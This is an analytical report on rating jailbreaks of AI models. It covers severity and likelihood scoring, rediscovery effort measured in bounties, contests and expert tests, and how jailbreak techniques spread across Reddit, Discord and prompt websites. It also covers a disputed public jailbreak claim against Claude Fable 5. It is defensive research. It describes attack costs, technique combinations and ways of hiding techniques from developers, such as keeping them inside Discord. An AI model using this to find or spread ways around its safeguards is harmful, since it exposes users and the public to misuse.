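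A second objection is that a reporter can only promise her own silence. If she found the technique in an afternoon, other people may have found it too, and some of them won't report it. This is a good reason not to score confidentiality, as Anthropic's July draft does. It is a weaker reason not to score how hard the technique is to rediscover, because that helps estimate how many people have found it without reporting it. If a technique took a specialist months to find, fewer other people have probably found it, although how many fewer depends on how often people independently find the same technique.

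Scoring confidentiality could also reward developers for keeping researchers quiet, since silence lowers a jailbreak's severity rating without any change to the model. Some bounty programs already require silence, and a developer that wanted better ratings would have a reason to extend those terms to more researchers. Silence does protect users for a while, but a framework could easily remove the incentive by scoring only how difficult a technique is to rediscover until the technique becomes public. The Forum's version comes close to this. Both frameworks are too new to show whether developers would silence more researchers to get better ratings.

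The last objection is that a low score gives developers an excuse to leave a serious flaw unfixed. Howard, in *Threat Modeling*, argued that doing nothing is rarely right, because someone may discover the flaw and force the company to fix it anyway. Still, a team with limited staff has to postpone some fixes, and an obscure flaw is often a reasonable one to postpone. The danger is postponing it without a deadline. LeBlanc's revised version of DREAD addressed this by setting a minimum response for each level of severity. A flaw of the highest severity got a fix no later than the next service pack (a bundle of updates), even if it was obscure and hard to exploit. A developer could do the same for jailbreaks by setting each deadline from severity alone and letting discoverability shorten it but never extend it.

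### How OWASP, CVSS and EPSS handle likelihood

OWASP scores how easily attackers can find a flaw separately from how widely the flaw is known. Ease of discovery runs from 1 (practically impossible) to 9 (automated tools can find it), and awareness runs from 1 (unknown to attackers) to 9 (public knowledge). These two scores correspond closely to how hard a jailbreak is to rediscover and how available it is. The analyst averages them with six other factors, such as the attackers' skill and motive, to get the likelihood, and rates impact separately.

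OWASP also tells analysts to consider the most dangerous group of attackers. Under that rule, an analyst scoring a technique that has leaked to a private chat group would rate the risk from the group's most dangerous member.

However, the averaging handles leaks badly. When a secret flaw becomes public knowledge, its awareness score rises from 1 to 9, but awareness is one of eight factors, so the likelihood rises by only one point. In OWASP's worked example, a flaw scores 3 for ease of discovery (difficult) and 9 for awareness (public knowledge). The 3 lowers the likelihood, but it shouldn't, because an attacker who can read about a flaw doesn't have to discover it. Using the higher of the two scores would reflect that attackers choose the easier route. OWASP warns that other rating methods are more mature.

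CVSS instead uses evidence that attackers can exploit a flaw or already do. Its only Threat metric is Exploit Maturity. An analyst chooses Attacked if someone has exploited the flaw, Proof-of-Concept if exploit code is public but nobody has reported an attack, and Unreported if neither is the case. The affected organization is responsible for setting the value, using sources such as public code sites and reports of current attacks (Rapid7, 2023). Analysts can check this evidence, whereas under DREAD they had to guess how hard a flaw would be for a stranger to find. For a jailbreak, the equivalent would be checking whether anyone has posted the technique and whether the developer has seen it in use. The weakness is that Unreported covers both a flaw nobody has found and one that a careful attacker is exploiting unnoticed.

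The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) replaces the analyst's judgment with a statistical estimate of the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. It covers the flaws in CVE, a public catalog of known software flaws. Resilient Cyber reports that EPSS uses more than 1,400 features and attack data from several security organizations. An earlier version, EPSS 3.0, let organizations cover the same risk with an eighth of the repair work that a CVSS-based strategy required. This figure is second-hand, but it is the best evidence here that people deciding what to fix first benefit from knowing how likely an attack is.

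A version of EPSS for jailbreaks would be hard to build. EPSS is trained on records of which flaws attackers exploited and when, and for hosted models most of that evidence is in developers' private logs. EPSS also scores only flaws that someone has already listed, so a similar system couldn't score a jailbreak technique that only its finder knows.

### Two jailbreaks, ranked four ways

Suppose a developer knows of two unfixed jailbreaks, one secret and one public. The secret one greatly speeds up expert attackers, but only the researcher who reported it has the technique. The public one saves a beginner an hour or so, and anyone can copy it from a forum, although it takes several attempts to work. The developer scores each jailbreak from 0 to 9 for severity and for likelihood, then tries different ways of combining the two scores.

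| | Secret jailbreak | Public jailbreak | Which comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | 9 | 2 | |
| Likelihood | 1 | 7 | |
| Scores added | 10 | 9 | Secret |
| Scores multiplied | 9 | 14 | Public |
| OWASP's matrix | Medium | Medium | Tie |
| Reported separately | High severity, low likelihood | Low severity, high likelihood | No ranking |

Adding the scores ranks the secret jailbreak slightly higher, while multiplying them ranks the public one clearly higher. OWASP's method converts each score to low, medium or high and looks up the combination in a matrix, which gives both jailbreaks the same rating. If the developer reports the scores separately, someone has to decide how much each score matters before the jailbreaks can be ranked.

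Multiplying scores measures expected harm only if the scores are proportional to the real probability of misuse and the damage it would do. Meier and colleagues and Howard both multiplied because expected harm is the product of those two quantities. Say misuse of the secret jailbreak would cost $500 million, with a 1% chance of happening this month, and misuse of the public one would cost $1 million, with an 80% chance. The expected losses are $5 million and $800,000, so the secret jailbreak is more urgent. Multiplying the scores gave the wrong answer because the severity scores of 9 and 2 shrank a five-hundredfold difference in damage to less than fivefold.

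Adding can work better when the scores are logarithmic, meaning that each extra point multiplies the underlying quantity by a fixed amount. If P is the probability of misuse and D is the damage, then

log(P × D) = log P + log D

so adding logarithmic scores is the same as multiplying the quantities themselves. Anthropic calls its scale "logarithmic in spirit". That would justify adding the four scores if a point on each axis stood for roughly the same multiple, which Anthropic's draft does not establish.

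Both methods depend on how likely a secret technique is to get out, which nobody knows. LeBlanc described discoverability as a wild guess at best. If the secret jailbreak's likelihood is 2 instead of 1, its product doubles to 18 and it overtakes the public one. In the dollar example, cutting the chance of misuse from 1% to 0.1% reduces the expected loss to $500,000 and puts the public jailbreak first.

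The methods also respond differently to a leak. If someone posts the secret technique and its likelihood rises to 8, its sum goes from 10 to 17, its product from 9 to 72, and its rating in OWASP's matrix from Medium to Critical. All three methods then rate it far above the public jailbreak, so the choice of formula matters most while a technique is still secret.

LeBlanc noticed a similar problem with DREAD's average. A well-known nuisance that scored 1 for damage and 10 for everything else averaged 8.2, the same as a hard-to-find flaw that would destroy the universe, which scored 1 for discoverability and 10 for everything else. His revised version calculated severity from damage, reliability and affected users, then added as many as four points for exploitability and discoverability. The nuisance now has a severity of 3 and gains four points, while the catastrophic flaw has a severity of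 5 and gains two, so they tie again at 7 out of 9. The revision helps only if readers can see the severity scores as well as the totals.

### What the remedies cost

Analysts could keep discoverability in the total and rescore each jailbreak on a schedule. A developer with a few dozen open jailbreaks can probably manage this, but a technique that leaks the day after a monthly review keeps its old, lower score for nearly a month. Rescoring as soon as the technique appears in public would be quicker, but it depends on someone noticing, and monitoring may miss private groups. Frequent changes also make ratings harder to plan around. *The DREAD Pirates* lists stable ratings among the properties people might want in a ranking system.

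Another remedy is to assume the maximum score unless there is evidence for a lower one, as FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) does with Threat metrics. This default removes the reward for keeping researchers quiet and the excuse for delay. But if nobody looks for the evidence, every flaw appears urgent. According to a CVSS guide by anpa1200, an organization with 500 flaws that never sets Exploit Maturity is scoring all 500 as if attackers were already exploiting them. A factor that never varies has little use, and Finite State's *All you need is exploit maturity* reports that FIRST dropped two older metrics because analysts almost always gave them the same values. Before lowering a jailbreak's score, a developer might have to pay for a well-funded search and show that it failed to rediscover the technique.

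Reporting likelihood separately from severity resolves more of the objections than either of these. A leak changes only the likelihood score, and a dangerous jailbreak is still rated severe if the researcher who found it keeps it secret. The drawback is that two scores don't establish what to do first. Two officials could read the same pair and reach opposite conclusions, which is roughly what the White House and Anthropic wanted a common scale to prevent.

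CISA's directive BOD 26-04 replaced CVSS-based repair requirements for US federal agencies with Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which uses a decision tree instead of a single score to decide how to respond to a flaw. Resilient Cyber cautions that the data SSVC depends on is still incomplete. To use a similar method for jailbreaks, a government would have to decide in advance how to respond to each combination of severity and likelihood, including when a catastrophic technique is known to be held by only one honest person.

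## How hard a technique is to find independently

A developer that learns of a secret jailbreak has to estimate how likely someone else is to find it, which depends on the effort needed to find it. Nobody can observe that effort directly, because people who intend to misuse a model don't announce how long they searched. Researchers instead have people or programs search for jailbreaks and record the effort. They can measure it in several ways, but each leaves something out.

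| Measure | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | Search time before the first success | How skilled the searchers were and what they already knew |
| Attempts | Prompts sent per success | The thought and preparation behind each prompt |
| Money | Charges for using the model | Labor, and the cost of building tools |
| Required access | The accounts, privileges or feedback a searcher needs | How much work remains once the searcher has them |
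| Share who succeed | The proportion of searchers who find a jailbreak | How long each person tried |
| Duplicate reports | How many people separately report the same technique | Anyone who finds it and keeps quiet |

### Contests with hundreds of searchers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a bug bounty that Anthropic ran to test a prototype of its classifiers. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to jailbreak Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got detailed answers to all ten of its forbidden questions, but nobody found one. The prototype also refused many harmless questions and was expensive to run, so it may have been harder to break than any version Anthropic could practically have sold.

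A search that finds no universal jailbreak still puts a lower bound on the average time needed to find one. Suppose finding one takes T hours on average and every hour of searching is equally likely to succeed. The chance of finding none in 3,000 hours is then exp(−3,000/T), which is 5% if T is 1,000 and about 0.2% if T is 500. The bounty is therefore good evidence that its participants would have needed more than about 1,000 hours on average to find a universal jailbreak, but not that they would never have found one.

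In February 2025, Anthropic ran a week-long public demonstration in which participants tried to jailbreak a model into answering eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it and had more than 300,000 exchanges with the model. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did after that. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline.

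One find in 3,700 hours is a small sample. Under the same assumption of a steady rate, the 95% confidence interval for the average time per find is about 660 to 146,000 hours. The results of the demonstration and the bounty are therefore consistent, even though only the demonstration produced a universal jailbreak.

About 1.2% of the participants answered all eight questions, and 0.3% did so with a universal jailbreak. These shares may be too high, because the participant total may leave out people who tried but never passed the first question. Anthropic's chart shows 339 people passing that question, the same as the total number of participants.

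Participants had two advantages over a real attacker. They could see from an automated grader when an answer was detailed enough, whereas an attacker would have to test dangerous instructions by following them. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, when normally it could investigate users who kept triggering them and block any technique it noticed. However, a real attacker might have more time and money, and Anthropic announced its prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 only on the third day.

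Anthropic had another result of zero in January 2026. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) reports that testers of its newer defenses made 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. This search was shorter than the bounty, so by the same calculation it rules out only average discovery times below about 570 hours.

### How long experts take

Specialists have needed far less time. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, has found a universal jailbreak in every one. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart. An expert took 10 minutes to jailbreak the earlier model into answering questions about biological misuse and more than 7 hours to do the same with the later one, a roughly fortyfold increase.

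The two times measure different things, however, because the expert found and applied a publicly known vulnerability on the earlier model, while the later model required a new jailbreak. The 10 minutes therefore mostly reflects how available a working technique was, and the 7 hours reflects how long it took to find one independently. Finding a new jailbreak for the earlier model would presumably have taken longer than 10 minutes, so the time needed for independent discovery may have risen less than fortyfold. An attacker who knew of the public vulnerability would still have noticed the full difference.

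The time also depends on what the attacker wants. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at the institute, Davies (2025) describes a model that took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Across developers, times ranged from about 30 minutes to 5 hours. He calls time to jailbreak a "pretty rough metric". A developer that reports only its time for biological misuse could make the whole model look much safer than it is.

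How hard a technique is to find also depends on how people can access the model. People who can download a model and run it themselves can cheaply remove its refusal training and switch off any separate classifiers, which is why the UK AI Security Institute found such models very quick to attack. A search time measured on a hosted model doesn't apply to a downloadable one, even if the two are equally capable.

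More recent jailbreaks for cyberattacks have also been found quickly. CNAS reports that in April 2026 the institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* adds that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, including tasks the model carried out over many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute couldn't check how well the final version worked because of a configuration problem.

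The institute jailbroke Claude Fable 5 within hours for single exchanges and within days for longer tasks, according to CNAS, which cites Anthropic's documentation for the model. CNAS does not call this jailbreak universal, and Anthropic said at the end of June that nobody had found a universal one. The security vendor Penligent reports that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 describes universal cyber jailbreaks from every round of the institute's testing before launch.

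The gap between one expert's seven hours and a crowd's 3,700 hours probably has more to do with the searchers' experience than with differences between the systems. Davies says his team also found several attacks while working with Anthropic on Constitutional Classifiers. His team looks for new attacks every day and had been doing so for two years, while anyone could join the public demonstration. The institute expects a novice to need far longer than its own experts.

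The effort needed to rediscover a technique depends on the attacker. A technique that takes an expert seven hours might be too hard for most amateurs to find but take a well-staffed criminal group only a morning. Automated search reduces this effort because a program can test far more variations than a person can.

### What an attacker can do with published techniques

FAR.AI's leaderboard, which includes a $58 jailbreak of Grok 4.5, measures how far an attacker can get with published techniques. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 techniques, mostly from research papers, code repositories, forums and chat servers. They adapted most of them instead of copying them, because developers tend to block exact prompts that circulate widely. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that some of the material takes about fifteen minutes to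 find with a search engine.

The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The researchers tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced specialist put together by hand. They tried each combination on a few harmful requests in five subjects: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and cyberattacks. They then ran longer tests on the combinations that did well. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in any one subject.

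| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of a random find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations worked, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and 1.8%. Knowing which techniques tend to work made each try 12 to 26 times as likely to succeed. The dollar figures come from the random search, so an attacker with that knowledge could expect to pay less.

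The $58 is the total cost of the random search on Grok, about $3,700, divided by the 63 jailbreaks it found. An attacker who needs only one jailbreak has to check that it works reliably, and he gains little from finding 63 if many are variations on the same idea. Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost for an attacker who screens each candidate on eight requests and tests only the promising ones in full, at $102 to $206 on Grok, depending on the subject, and $307 to $581 on Gemini.

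The cost estimate depends heavily on the method used. For cyberattacks on Grok, the average cost is $24, but the estimate is $206 for an attacker who screens candidates and $954 for one who tests every candidate in full. Grok is the cheapest to break by every method, followed by Gemini, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the dollar figures. None of the figures includes the labor of building FAR.AI's tools, which an ordinary attacker wouldn't have.

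Biology is an exception to the overall prices. The random search found no universal jailbreak for it on any of the four models, including Grok, so the $58 figure is a poor guide to what a terrorist would have to spend to get help with a pathogen.

For Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the $14,200 is a statistical lower limit. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, the share that would work is probably below 0.3%, by the same reasoning that gave the 1,000-hour figure from the bounty's zero result. As many as 300,000 of the 100 million combinations could therefore still work. The automated scoring may also have missed jailbreaks among the combinations tested. When people checked a sample of earlier results, the scoring had overlooked about 24% of the real jailbreaks.

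Timm and colleagues left out methods that adjust an attack according to the model's replies because these cost more to run, though they note that such methods can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. This omission helps explain why FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 around the start of July, even though the UK institute had found one in six hours in April. OpenAI's updates in between may also be part of the reason. A model that passes FAR.AI's test is hard to break with published techniques alone, but a specialist may still be able to break it with a new one.

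### Results for newer models

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, runs public contests in which people try to break them. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists 4,508 participants and 5.7 million attempts for the November 2026 contest. About 2.8% of attempts succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

Only 1,179 participants, or 26%, succeeded at least once. If every attempt had a 2.8% chance of success regardless of who made it, 200 attempts would almost certainly have been enough for one success, and the average participant made more than 1,200. Either most people gave up early or a minority were much better at it, and probably both. The successful participants averaged 133 successes each, so the overall 2.8% rate isn't typical of beginners or experts.

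Low failure rates can also mislead when an attacker can keep trying. On Gray Swan's separate test of safeguards against biological misuse, GPT-6.2 Astra failed in 2.9% of attempts and Gemini 4 Neon in 6.2%. If attempts were independent, 50 attempts at 2.9% would give a 77% chance of at least one success. In practice they aren't, since an attacker learns from failures and the developer may suspend the account. One success is also much less than a universal jailbreak, so these rates don't establish how hard a reusable technique is to find.

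OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Like Anthropic's average for its classifiers, this is a company's own figure for a fixed set of jailbreaks, so it is more useful for comparing models than for estimating how long a jailbreak takes to find.

### The chance that someone else finds it

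A developer can convert a search cost into the chance of rediscovery if it also knows how much other people are searching. Suppose a find takes 500 hours of searching on average, and everyone else together searches for 1,000 hours a week. They will make two finds a week on average. If finds occur at random at a steady rate, the chance of at least one find within t weeks is

P = 1 − exp(−t × H / T)

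where H is the number of hours people search each week and T is the average number of hours per find. For one week this gives 1 − exp(−2), or about 86%. If a find takes 5,000 hours instead, the chance falls to 18%.

The estimate depends heavily on whether a find means the reported technique or any universal jailbreak. If the reported technique itself takes 500 hours to find, someone else will probably find it within a week. But contests and expert tests usually measure the time to find any universal jailbreak. If there are 60 equally easy ones and searchers find an average of two a week, the chance that someone finds the reported one in a given week is 1 − exp(−2/60), or about 3%. The reported technique is then much more likely to stay secret, but its secrecy offers less protection because an attacker can use any of the other 59.

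Most people who search for jailbreaks don't intend to misuse them. If would-be attackers account for 1% of the 1,000 hours spent searching each week, they search for 10 hours. Their chance of finding the technique is about 2% in one week and 65% over a year. A developer might reasonably accept that risk for a week but not for a year.

Nobody outside the attackers' circles knows how long they search, so H is a guess. The rate of discovery also changes over time. In Anthropic's demonstration, all the complete successes came in the last two days, perhaps because participants had learned from earlier failures. A related publication can speed up many searchers at once, as can news that a jailbreak exists, because people then know there is something to find. A change to the model's safeguards can slow them all down.

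### Estimating how many techniques exist

Duplicate reports avoid the need to guess how long anyone searched. Suppose two teams test the same model separately. One finds 20 techniques, the other finds 15, and 5 appear on both lists. The first team has found 5 of the second team's 15, or one third. If it has also found one third of all the techniques that exist, the total is

N = 20 × 15 / 5 = 60

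The teams have found 30 different techniques between them, so about 30 remain to be found. Biologists call this method capture–recapture and use it to estimate animal populations from the number of marked animals they catch a second time.

The method works only if the teams search independently and every technique is equally easy to find. Teams that test jailbreaks read the same papers and forums, so they tend to find the same things. Easy techniques also appear on both lists, while hard ones appear on neither. Both effects increase the overlap and make the estimate too low. If two teams agreed to divide the work, their lists would overlap less and the estimate would be too high.

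The set of techniques also has to stay the same during the search, but a developer may block some of them or replace the model before the second team has finished. And someone has to decide when two techniques are the same. The estimate rises to 100 if a strict judge finds only 3 matches between the lists, and falls to 30 if a lenient one finds 10. Timm and colleagues faced a similar problem with their 63 jailbreaks of Grok, and used a consistent rule of discounting combinations that shared many techniques.

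Developers that run bounties are in the best position to count duplicate submissions. Gleave points out that OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounties for biological and similar risks bind participants to secrecy, so outsiders can't easily collect the same data from them. A developer could publish the number of duplicates without revealing any technique.

In 2017, a RAND study of zero-day flaws, meaning flaws the vendor doesn't yet know about, and a paper by Herr, Schneier and Morris both examined how often different people discover the same software flaw. Their rates are a poor guide to jailbreaks. Two people who find a software flaw can usually confirm that they have found the same mistake in the same code, whereas many different prompts can exploit one weakness in a model. People can also look for jailbreaks in plain language, without knowing how to read code, which should make rediscovery more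 common. However, developers often replace models and retrain classifiers, so a technique may stop working before a second person finds it.

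## How techniques spread through public channels

Someone who wants a jailbreak can often use one that another person has already posted instead of discovering their own. How much effort this saves depends on the channel. A stranger can copy a prompt from a public website in minutes, but may never see the same prompt if it is shared in a private chat.

### What each channel does to availability

Closed chat groups increase availability the least. The chat service Discord consists of separate servers, which people join through invitation links. Members can test and improve a prompt together, but search engines don't index their conversations.

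Anyone can read and search the posts on a forum such as Reddit. The comments also help attackers, because people who have tried a jailbreak often discuss whether it works. Social media can reach more people faster, but a post there may show only a model's output. Readers then learn that a jailbreak exists without learning how to reproduce it.

Websites that collect prompts also save users the work of choosing one. JailbreakChat, which was popular in 2023, let users vote on jailbreaks and listed the highest-rated first. AIPRM, a browser extension with about a million users, offered thousands of shared prompts inside ChatGPT, including a few jailbreaks.

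Research papers often explain why a technique works, so a reader can write new versions after a developer blocks the original wording. Some papers describe programs that generate jailbreaks automatically. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) left these attacks out of the main dataset in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* because they considered them less common, costly to run and dependent on expertise. Published code makes such attacks easier to use. Researchers also gather other people's jailbreaks from many sources and publish them as a single download.

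Packaging a technique as a tool makes it more available and easier to weaponize, because people can use it without understanding it. By late 2023, some users of prompt websites were bundling a jailbreak with a model and offering the combination as a service. Security companies also build known jailbreaks into scanners that customers run against their own systems.

Criminal markets sell similar services, but there is little evidence about them. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) mentions that jailbreak prompts increasingly appear in underground services that misuse public models, but gives no figures. A seller has good reason to hide a technique from competitors and the developer, so a jailbreak could be on sale for months without spreading further.

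*PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) describes a rough division of labor among the open channels. People share early findings on Reddit, test them together on Discord, collect the successful ones on the code-sharing site GitHub and publicize them on X. A technique can skip any of these steps, and the dated evidence from 2023 shows that some techniques stayed on one platform for months.

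### How jailbreaks spread in 2023

Shen and colleagues describe their work as the first systematic study of jailbreak prompts shared online. They collected 15,140 prompts, posted between December 2022 and December 2023, from three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three websites and two public datasets. They counted 1,405 of them as jailbreaks, relying mostly on labels from each platform's users. Three reviewers checked a sample of 400 prompts and almost always agreed on which were jailbreaks.

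To trace how a jailbreak spread, the researchers had to recognize altered copies of it. They compared every pair of jailbreaks by counting the single-character edits needed to turn one into the other, and linked pairs with a similarity score above 0.5. A clustering algorithm then sorted the linked jailbreaks into 131 groups.

About 91% of the groups contained fewer than nine prompts. On average, two accounts shared the prompts in each of these small groups on two of the 14 sources over 42 days, while 24 accounts shared those in each larger group on seven sources over 208 days. Shen and colleagues suggest that people pass on the jailbreaks that work and write variants of them, while the rest disappear.

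Jailbreaks usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached websites an average of 23 days later. The earliest large group, called "Basic", contains the original "Do Anything Now" prompt. It first appeared on a Reddit forum on January 8, 2023, and variants began to appear on other Reddit forums and Discord about a month later.

A technique posted on Reddit is already public, so those 23 days don't give a developer time to respond before disclosure. One of the three forums had 2.3 million members. The average also excludes jailbreaks that never reached a website and any time a prompt spent in private before it first appeared in the study's sources.

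The route also changed during the study. From September 2023, websites supplied more than 75% of new jailbreak prompts each month. Two of the later large groups appeared only on one website, FlowGPT, so for jailbreaks like these there was no delay between forum and website.

One group of prompts, "Anarchy", spread much more slowly. It started on Discord and took 109 days to reach websites and 142 to reach Reddit. The researchers found Discord comments in which users explicitly asked others not to post the prompts on public platforms, to avoid detection. The prompts appeared over 159 days in total, and for about two thirds of that time they were on Discord alone.

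The rating frameworks' published descriptions don't cover a technique shared within a private group, and "Anarchy" shows that a technique can stay in that position for months. Such a group may also be less private than its members think. Shen and colleagues found the Discord servers through a public directory, and a patient attacker could presumably have done the same.

A small number of people did much of the sharing. Of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks, 79% did so only once, while 28 kept posting them for more than 100 days. The most active account refined and shared 36 jailbreaks on three Discord servers over 250 days, and quickly adapted prompts written for GPT-3.5 to newer models. A developer could learn a lot by watching a few dozen such accounts, although their owners might open new ones if they noticed.

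### Total popularity and recent growth

Piet and colleagues used archived vote counts from JailbreakChat to reconstruct when each jailbreak became popular. The Internet Archive had saved 188 copies of the site's data between February and December 2023, including the votes for and against each prompt. After removing unsuitable prompts, the researchers could track the net votes (votes for minus votes against) of 76 jailbreaks over time.

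They then simulated which jailbreaks people would have used each day, assuming two kinds of user. Novices want something that works and tend to come across well-known prompts, so they choose according to total net votes. Experienced users follow the latest discussions, so they choose according to how fast a prompt is gaining votes. For either kind of user, the probability of choosing jailbreak i is

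P(i) = w(i) / (w(1) + w(2) + … + w(m))

where m is the number of jailbreaks listed. For novices, the weight w is the jailbreak's net votes, and for experienced users it is the number of net votes the jailbreak is gaining per day. Negative values count as zero.

Suppose the site lists an old jailbreak with 1,000 net votes, gaining 2 a day, and a new one with 50 net votes, gaining 18 a day. A novice picks the new one about 5% of the time, and an experienced user picks it 90% of the time. Piet and colleagues assumed equal numbers of novices and experienced users, which would give the new jailbreak about 47% of all use.

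Scoring discoverability by total votes can make a new jailbreak look obscure just as the most experienced users are switching to it. It can also overstate the danger of an old jailbreak, since many people who voted for it won't change their vote after the developer blocks it. Recent growth in votes is more useful for identifying new threats early, while the total is a better guide to what a casual user will find.

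The researchers assumed these two kinds of user, though, and had no records of what real users chose. They also counted each jailbreak as appearing only on its "peak day", when it received the most net votes. That makes sense for simulating widespread use, but it leaves out the early period when only a few people had the technique.

Piet and colleagues used the simulation to test detectors, which are classifiers that try to recognize jailbreaks in user prompts. They combined 3,000 simulated uses, about 900 jailbreaks from Shen and colleagues' data, and 19,650 harmless prompts. They trained one detector on the first month of data and never updated it. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

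The researchers retrained another detector every week, treating its own judgments of the previous week's prompts as correct. It caught 99.7% of jailbreaks while wrongly flagging 0.1% of harmless prompts. The detector without updates caught 95.8% at the same false alarm rate. Retraining on perfect human labels did no better than retraining on the detector's own judgments, which suggests that public jailbreaks changed slowly enough for an automated defense to keep up.

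The self-trained detector caught 97.3% of jailbreaks when it started with only one week of labeled data, compared with 99.8% for a version that people kept correcting, with both allowed to wrongly flag 0.3% of harmless prompts. The simulation's design may also partly explain the slow rate of change, because it drew 3,000 uses from only 76 jailbreaks and half the simulated users preferred those with the most votes.

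The self-trained detector caught only 10% and 14% of the prompts that produced harmful output in two kinds of automated attack absent from its training data. A different method, which checks whether a suspicious prompt also unlocks other harmful requests, caught 51% and 79%. When a technique circulates publicly, developers get examples to train on that they would not have if a private group kept it to itself.

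### More recent measurements

Between January and May 2025, Gasmi and colleagues collected 198 jailbreaks and similar attacks from online communities and tested them on nine commercial models. Their system monitors Reddit, Discord, GitHub and X, and scores each attack partly on how widely people have adopted it and how long it lasts. However, they describe their analysis as cross-sectional. It covers one period and doesn't follow each technique from platform to platform, so it can't provide a newer figure to compare with the 23 days.

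They also found that attacks often failed to transfer between models. In 2023, by contrast, the best ChatGPT jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues tested succeeded at least 91% of the time on four models from other developers. If techniques now transfer less easily, a widely shared technique may not work on the model an analyst is worried about, so any measure of spread should record which models the technique works on.

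*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) compares jailbreak attempts in specialist communities with conversations on general platforms and finds mostly negligible or small differences in complexity. This suggests that ordinary users could copy much of what specialists share, although a simple prompt may still have taken someone a long time to think of. Several of the datasets had no dates or covered only short periods, so the researchers couldn't use them to trace changes over time.

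In *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, Hall (2026) reports that 11 old jailbreaks from 0DIN's catalog worked on Claude Fable 5 on launch day, compared with 91 on Claude Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. 0DIN's test ended early when Anthropic suspended access, so Hall treats 11 as a minimum.

If the count is right, people already had working techniques for Fable 5 before it existed. But the only source for these figures is 0DIN, which also markets a jailbreak scanner, and Hall doesn't explain how 0DIN decided that a jailbreak worked. He also doesn't say how many of the 11 were public, and a bug bounty program's catalog can include techniques that only the program and the finder know.

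### Public claims about Claude Fable 5

Soon after Fable 5 launched on June 9, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed on X that he had jailbroken it. His claim was separate from the Amazon report. He said he had obtained useful information on subjects including cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives, and posted screenshots as evidence. He also posted what he said was the model's system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before any user writes to it.

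The security news site GBHackers covered the claimed jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 on June 11. In Japan, @IT's *Claude Fable 5が早速脱獄される ある研究者が検証結果を公開* (2026) relayed that report on June 15. Later that month, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) stated as fact that someone had bypassed the model's restrictions.

Anthropic denied that this was a real jailbreak. It told SecurityWeek that Fable 5 had not produced some of the outputs and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. In its view, Pliny had got the model to continue after it refused, which is possible with nearly all such models, but had not defeated the separate classifiers that guard against the worst misuse. Anthropic also reviewed recent use of the model more widely and found no sign that anyone had bypassed those safeguards to produce truly dangerous content.

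Outsiders could confirm very little of either account. Screenshots don't prove which model wrote a text, and only Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in the answer, could check them against its logs. @IT reported on June 15 that no one had confirmed use of the model in a real cyberattack, but this was only six days after the launch, and attackers rarely announce their methods.

VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* noted that Anthropic had not confirmed that the purported system prompt was genuine, and that unofficial copies can be incomplete, altered or out of date. Even a genuine copy wouldn't show that the safeguards had failed. Anthropic publishes its system prompts itself, and its severity scale excludes techniques for extracting them.

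Some reports also overstated the post's effects. On June 16, Hall blamed the government's export controls on Pliny's viral jailbreak rather than the Amazon report. The mistake was understandable because, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the government's letter had given no details of its concern.

An analyst rating this case for discoverability would have to distinguish the spread of the claim from the spread of the technique. The claim reached readers in at least two languages within a week. The press described Pliny's methods in general terms. These descriptions could help a skilled person, but they are much less useful than a working prompt. A score based on headline counts would be very high, even though the technique might have been hard to reproduce or might not have worked at all.

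### Six indicators of spread

A developer or outside researcher could track how far a technique has spread with six indicators, all of which have some precedent.

| Indicator | What to record | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| First appearance | Date and place of the earliest known copy | January 8, 2023, on Reddit, for the "Basic" group |
| Platforms | Which platforms have a copy, and since when | An average of seven sources for the larger groups of 2023 |
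| Reach | Views, members or votes, and how fast they are growing | Archived votes from JailbreakChat |
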